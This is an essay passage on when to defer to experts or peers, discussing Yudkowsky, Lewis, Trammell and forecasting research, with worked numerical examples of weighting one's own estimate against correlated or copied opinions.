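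This is an argument about bias. Traders have a reason to remove a bias from a share price, but a bias shared by a whole committee can persist. However, an outsider can't infer from poor incentives which way the committee is biased, or even whether it is. She can therefore treat the consensus as less precise, but she can't correct it. To give her own estimate as much weight as her four friends' average, the driver would have to suspect them of a shared bias with an SD of about 17 kilometres and be free of it herself.

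In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that contrarianism can make sense when many experts might agree with the outsider but something stops them from acting on what they know. In that case an institution's policy is a poor guide to what experts believe, and someone can reject the policy while deferring to the experts.

The Bank of Japan may be such a case, since several Nobel laureates had also criticised its policy. One reply to the chapter points out that someone who understood none of the economics could have reached the same conclusion by siding with economists who had good records. So the example can't show whether people should defer or judge for themselves.

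The result also may not have supported him. The bank began creating much more money in 2013, and Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's economy then grew by 2.3% after a period of decline. But in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) found no decline in the official figures before 2013, apart from the global recession, and no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the following decade. Barnett concludes that these figures don't vindicate critics of the old policy, but he doesn't conclude that the policy was right.

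A fair test of the theory would first classify many institutions by their incentives, then compare how often outsiders' criticisms of each kind of institution turned out to be correct. A few examples picked by an author aren't a fair test, because he may remember his successes better than his failures.

Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression. An hour a day in front of a small lightbox hadn't helped her, but sunlight in Chile had. He found no studies of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 putting up 130 light bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter and partly returned the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence that the bulbs worked, and he says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably.

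Trying brighter lights was still reasonable, even for someone who usually trusts doctors. The lack of studies didn't mean that doctors had rejected the idea, and the experiment was cheap and would soon give a result. People who can easily get new evidence don't need to decide first whose judgement is better.

### Finding out who is a peer

One commenter on Lewis's essay accepts that a peer's opinion deserves equal weight if we have verified that it is honest and independent, but says this rarely happens in real life. Many people repeat what someone else said instead of admitting that they don't know. If the original source was lying, the lie can look like a consensus.

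Doubts about whether others judged independently can justify giving one's own estimate more weight. Suppose nine people disagree with someone who is as accurate as each of them. If all ten judged independently, the weight on the person's own estimate should be 0.10. If eight of the nine copied the ninth, it should be 0.50. If the person considers these two possibilities equally likely, and sets the weights before hearing the estimates, it should be 0.36. Copying alone can never justify a weight above 0.50, because a copied estimate is still as accurate as one's own. A higher weight requires evidence that the others are dishonest, biased or less accurate.

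Cranks also believe that they reason better than average, so a modest person who believes this might estimate their own accuracy from the record of everyone who does. Yudkowsky objects elsewhere in his book that this ignores other information people have about their own reasoning, such as whether they have practised estimating and studied common mistakes.

People should use everything they know about the variance of their own estimates. But they can choose which facts about themselves to emphasise, and a crank will do the same. A record of past estimates is better evidence than a list of qualifications because it includes the failures too.

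According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky sees little reason to move towards an irrational person's opinion, while the economist Robin Hanson thinks that irrational people still benefit from moving towards each other. If irrationality only makes errors larger, Hanson is right, because even a poor estimate should get some weight. That weight is close to zero only if the errors are enormous or include a large bias that nobody can correct.

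Another commenter on Lewis's essay argues that critics don't choose their topics at random. They look for questions on which the consensus is especially likely to be wrong, so they may be right to disagree more often than an average person would be. This argument holds if they choose a question because of evidence of bias, such as poor incentives, but not if they choose it because the consensus seems so wrong to them. If the driver compares her estimates with her friends' for a hundred towns and picks the widest gap, her own error still accounts for four-fifths of that gap on average, as it would for any other town.

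### Deferring to one's own community

A person may also belong to a group whose beliefs most other people reject. In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell discusses this problem in the effective altruism community, which tries to find the best ways of doing good. He used to think that its members should trust one another no more than anyone else on disputed questions, because trusting one another more creates an echo chamber. He now thinks a person should move towards the group if they know its members started with ordinary views and changed them because of something they learned, but towards everyone else if the members held unusual views from the start.

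In his example, half the population are sceptics who give a statement a prior probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts who give it 1/2. A researcher investigates. There is a 10% chance that her findings justify raising anyone's credence by 1/6, a 10% chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance that she learns nothing useful. Afterwards, everyone hears that her credence is 1/2.

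She could be a sceptic who found supporting evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so someone who knows nothing else about her should raise their credence by only 1/9 × 1/6, or about 0.02. Someone who knows that she used to be a sceptic should raise it by the full 1/6, or about 0.17. Someone who knows that she was always an enthusiast shouldn't change it.

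If a whole group holds the same unusual prior, that prior acts like a shared bias, and agreement within the group doesn't correct it. To find out how much of the group's belief comes from that prior, we would need to know what members thought before they studied the question and whether later members joined because they already agreed.

Trammell gives the community's views significantly more weight than other people's on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks research changed many members' minds. He gives them only slightly more weight on whether AI threatens human existence, because many early members worried about this before much research existed, and people who found the idea plausible were more likely to stay. He gives them less weight than other people's on polyamory, because he thinks the community attracts people with unusually open personalities and hasn't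 studied the question especially carefully. These are his own judgements about the community's history, and he expects readers to disagree.

He also warns against dismissing outsiders because they know fewer of the arguments. Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments for Sikhism best, but most other people remain unconvinced, and that is evidence too. An insider can discount that evidence only if they know something outsiders don't about how the group came to its belief.

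### Two cases with numbers

Suppose an untrained landowner guesses that an oak is 300 years old, and such guesses have an SD of 80 years. Nine tree surveyors each measure the trunk and estimate the tree's age with an SD of 40 years. Their estimates average 220 years. Nobody is biased, and all errors are independent. She should give her own guess a weight of 0.03 and conclude that the tree is about 222 years old. The table shows how her answer changes if the surveyors share errors that she doesn't.

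| What is true of the surveyors | Weight on her own guess | Combined estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 0.03 | 222 |
| Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 | 0.08 | 226 |
| Eight of them copied the ninth | 0.20 | 236 |
| They share an unknown bias with an SD of 79 years | 0.50 | 260 |

To trust herself as much as the surveyors, she would have to suspect that they share a bias about twice as large as one surveyor's usual error, and have good reason to think her own guess is free of it. They could share such a bias if they all used a table of growth rates that was badly wrong for this kind of soil. She could check the table against ring counts from trees felled nearby.

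Now suppose she specializes in tree rings and has just taken a core from the trunk. The core suggests the oak is 220 years old, with an SD of 20 years. Twenty books give its age as 300, but the figure in all of them comes from one early survey with an SD of 40 years. Her errors and the survey's are independent, and neither measurement is biased.

If she mistook the books for twenty independent estimates, each with an SD of 40, she would give her own measurement a weight of only 0.17 and conclude that the tree was 287 years old. But the books all repeat one measurement, so she should give her own a weight of 0.8, which puts the tree's age at 236 years. She might have guessed that the books were copying even without finding the survey, because twenty independent estimates with that SD would be very unlikely to all come to 300.

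She should also allow for the chance that she misread the core. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that a misreading would give her figure an SD of 100 years. Given the gap between her 220 and the books' 300, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a misreading to 28%. Her combined estimate rises to 251, which is still closer to her own figure than to the books'.

Lewis could accept this answer. He says that a person with private evidence should forecast what the experts would think after seeing it, with some allowance for people's tendency to overrate their own discoveries. He adds that publishing is the natural way to check. If other specialists examine her core and still say 300, she should think it much more likely that she misread it. Beckstead's rule gives the same answer, because members of his coalition would have her evidence, including what she knows about the books.

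### What deference does to the next person

Deferring can make a person more accurate and still make their opinion less useful to others. Suppose three people with equal variances and independent errors make estimates x₁, x₂ and x₃, and speak in turn. The first reports her own estimate. The second reports the average of his own estimate and the first report. The third averages both reports with her own estimate:

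[x₁ + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + x₃] ÷ 3 = x₁/2 + x₂/6 + x₃/3

The first person gets half the weight because her estimate reaches the third person both directly and through the second. The variance of the result, as a share of one person's variance, is 1/4 + 1/36 + 1/9 = 0.39. Equal weights would have given 0.33. If each person has an SD of 20 kilometres, the final SD is 12.5 kilometres, compared with 11.5 under equal weights.

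The loss is small with three people but grows as the chain gets longer. If everyone averages all the earlier reports equally with their own estimate, the first person's estimate has a weight of 1/2 in every later report, the second's 1/6 and the third's 1/12. The variance of a report never falls below 0.29 times that of a single estimate, so the thousandth person does no better than someone with about three and a half independent estimates. Their SD is 10.8 kilometres, compared with 0.6 if all thousand estimates were weighted equally.

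If the third person knows what the second did, she can avoid the problem by ignoring the first report and giving the second a weight of 2/3. But in ordinary conversation, people rarely say how much of their opinion came from someone else.

### Experts who talk before they report

Experts often compare notes before anyone asks for their opinions. Fernandes (2026), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, works out what this does to the average of their forecasts. In his model, the experts are unbiased and equally accurate, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. Each expert hears the original forecasts of their contacts, averages these with their own and reports the result. A decision-maker who doesn't know who talked to whom then averages the reports. If σ² is the variance of one forecast:

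variance of the final average = σ² × [r + (1 − r)Q]

Q is the sum of the squares of the original forecasts' final weights. It is smallest, at 1/n, when all n forecasts have the same weight. Talking therefore can't improve the final average in this model, because the experts exchange only numbers that the decision-maker would have averaged anyway. It also doesn't bias the average.

Talking doesn't make the average less accurate if every expert has the same number of contacts. If the driver and her four friends all tell one another their estimates, everyone reports 124 and the average is still 124, with an SD of 8.9 kilometres. But if each friend talks only to the driver, her estimate influences all five reports and gets a weight of 0.44 in the average, while each friend's gets 0.14, and the SD rises to 10.4 kilometres.

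Fernandes calls this arrangement a star. In a large star, the central expert's forecast gets almost half the weight, although it is no more accurate than anyone else's. The average has the lowest variance with 15 experts, and consulting more makes it slightly worse. With 100 experts and an error correlation of 0.2, the variance is 91% higher than if the decision-maker had received the original forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 6% higher, because averaging can't remove most of the error even from the original forecasts.

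These results concern people who share only their conclusions. When people also share reasons, they may correct each other's mistakes, as the pairs in the contrast experiments seemed to do. The model assumes that everyone correctly weights the forecasts they hear, but people usually favour their own.

### Reporting one opinion and acting on another

Lewis's remedy is to report one's own estimate but act on one's all-things-considered belief, so the driver would report 100 but act on 124. If everyone in the chain does this, the third person receives two independent estimates and can give them the same weight as their own.

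philosophybear (2023), in *Rationalism and social rationalism*, makes a similar proposal under the name "double booking". A doctor may believe that an unpopular cancer treatment is better than the standard one. If all doctors with unusual opinions kept quiet because most of their colleagues disagreed, medicine would improve more slowly. But patients would probably want their own doctor to lean heavily towards the majority view when choosing a treatment. The doctor should therefore argue for the unpopular treatment in public and usually prescribe the standard one.

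In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could normally see other people's forecasts before making their own. Across 2,147 earnings announcements, users who had looked at others' forecasts made more accurate ones themselves, but they put less weight on their private information and made the average forecast less accurate.

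People may look at others' forecasts mainly when they know little themselves, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users until those users had made their own. The users could then see the other forecasts and revise theirs. The same people therefore provided both their own estimate and something like an all-things-considered belief.

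In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the first forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 stocks, significantly less accurate for two, and tied for one. If both methods were equally good and the stocks were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time. Estimize began hiding the consensus from all users in November 2015, and its average forecast became more accurate over the following year. Other things may also have changed that year, so the pilot is better evidence than the later improvement.

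*Following the crowd* (Roddel, 2019), a university article about the research, reports that the site's average forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see other estimates, and 57% of the time when they could. The users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, so following them didn't necessarily bring better information into the average.

Da and Huang point out that overconfident users can make the average more accurate because their estimates retain more of their private information. Egocentric discounting may therefore help a group that later averages its members' opinions, even though it makes each member less accurate.

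Separate reporting has practical problems outside a forecasting site. One of Lewis's readers imagines a researcher who publishes evidence that dental floss causes cancer but goes on flossing because other dentists disagree. People might decide that the researcher doesn't believe the published claim, or is bad at acting on it. The reader suggests reporting both opinions, the researcher's own and the one that takes other dentists' views into account. This also gives listeners the researcher's own estimate, which they need for averaging, if the researcher says clearly which opinion is which.

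philosophybear suggests speaking up on important questions where one's own credence is far from society's. A commenter worries that someone who gives an important claim a 2% chance, when society gives it 1%, would loudly insist that it was true. People would stop trusting the speaker or, worse, start to copy them. philosophybear replies that one can argue for a claim without lying about how probable it is.

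The line between speaking and acting is also unclear for researchers. Choosing an experiment is an action, but if scientists always acted on the consensus, few would test unpopular ideas. philosophybear therefore makes exceptions for actions that explore competing ideas, for low stakes, and for people with powerful evidence that the majority lacks. Lewis thinks it can be worth working on an idea that is probably wrong, because if many researchers do this, one of them may find a better idea. He admits that many people may be unable to devote their careers to an idea they don't expect to succeed.

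A commenter on Trammell's essay objects to acting on all-things-considered credences. Suppose someone thinks a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. The plan is worth $900 on the person's own view and $10 on the experts' view, which average to $455. Averaging the probabilities and the payoffs separately gives 50% and $550, which would make the plan worth only $275.

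Trammell replies that the chance of success and the value of success are often related, and that ordinary probabilities can handle this. The example supports him. Someone who thinks each view is equally likely to be right should calculate the plan's worth on each view and average the results, which gives $455. The figure of $275 is wrong because it averages the probability and the payoff separately, even though learning that the plan would work should change one's estimate of how much it would earn.
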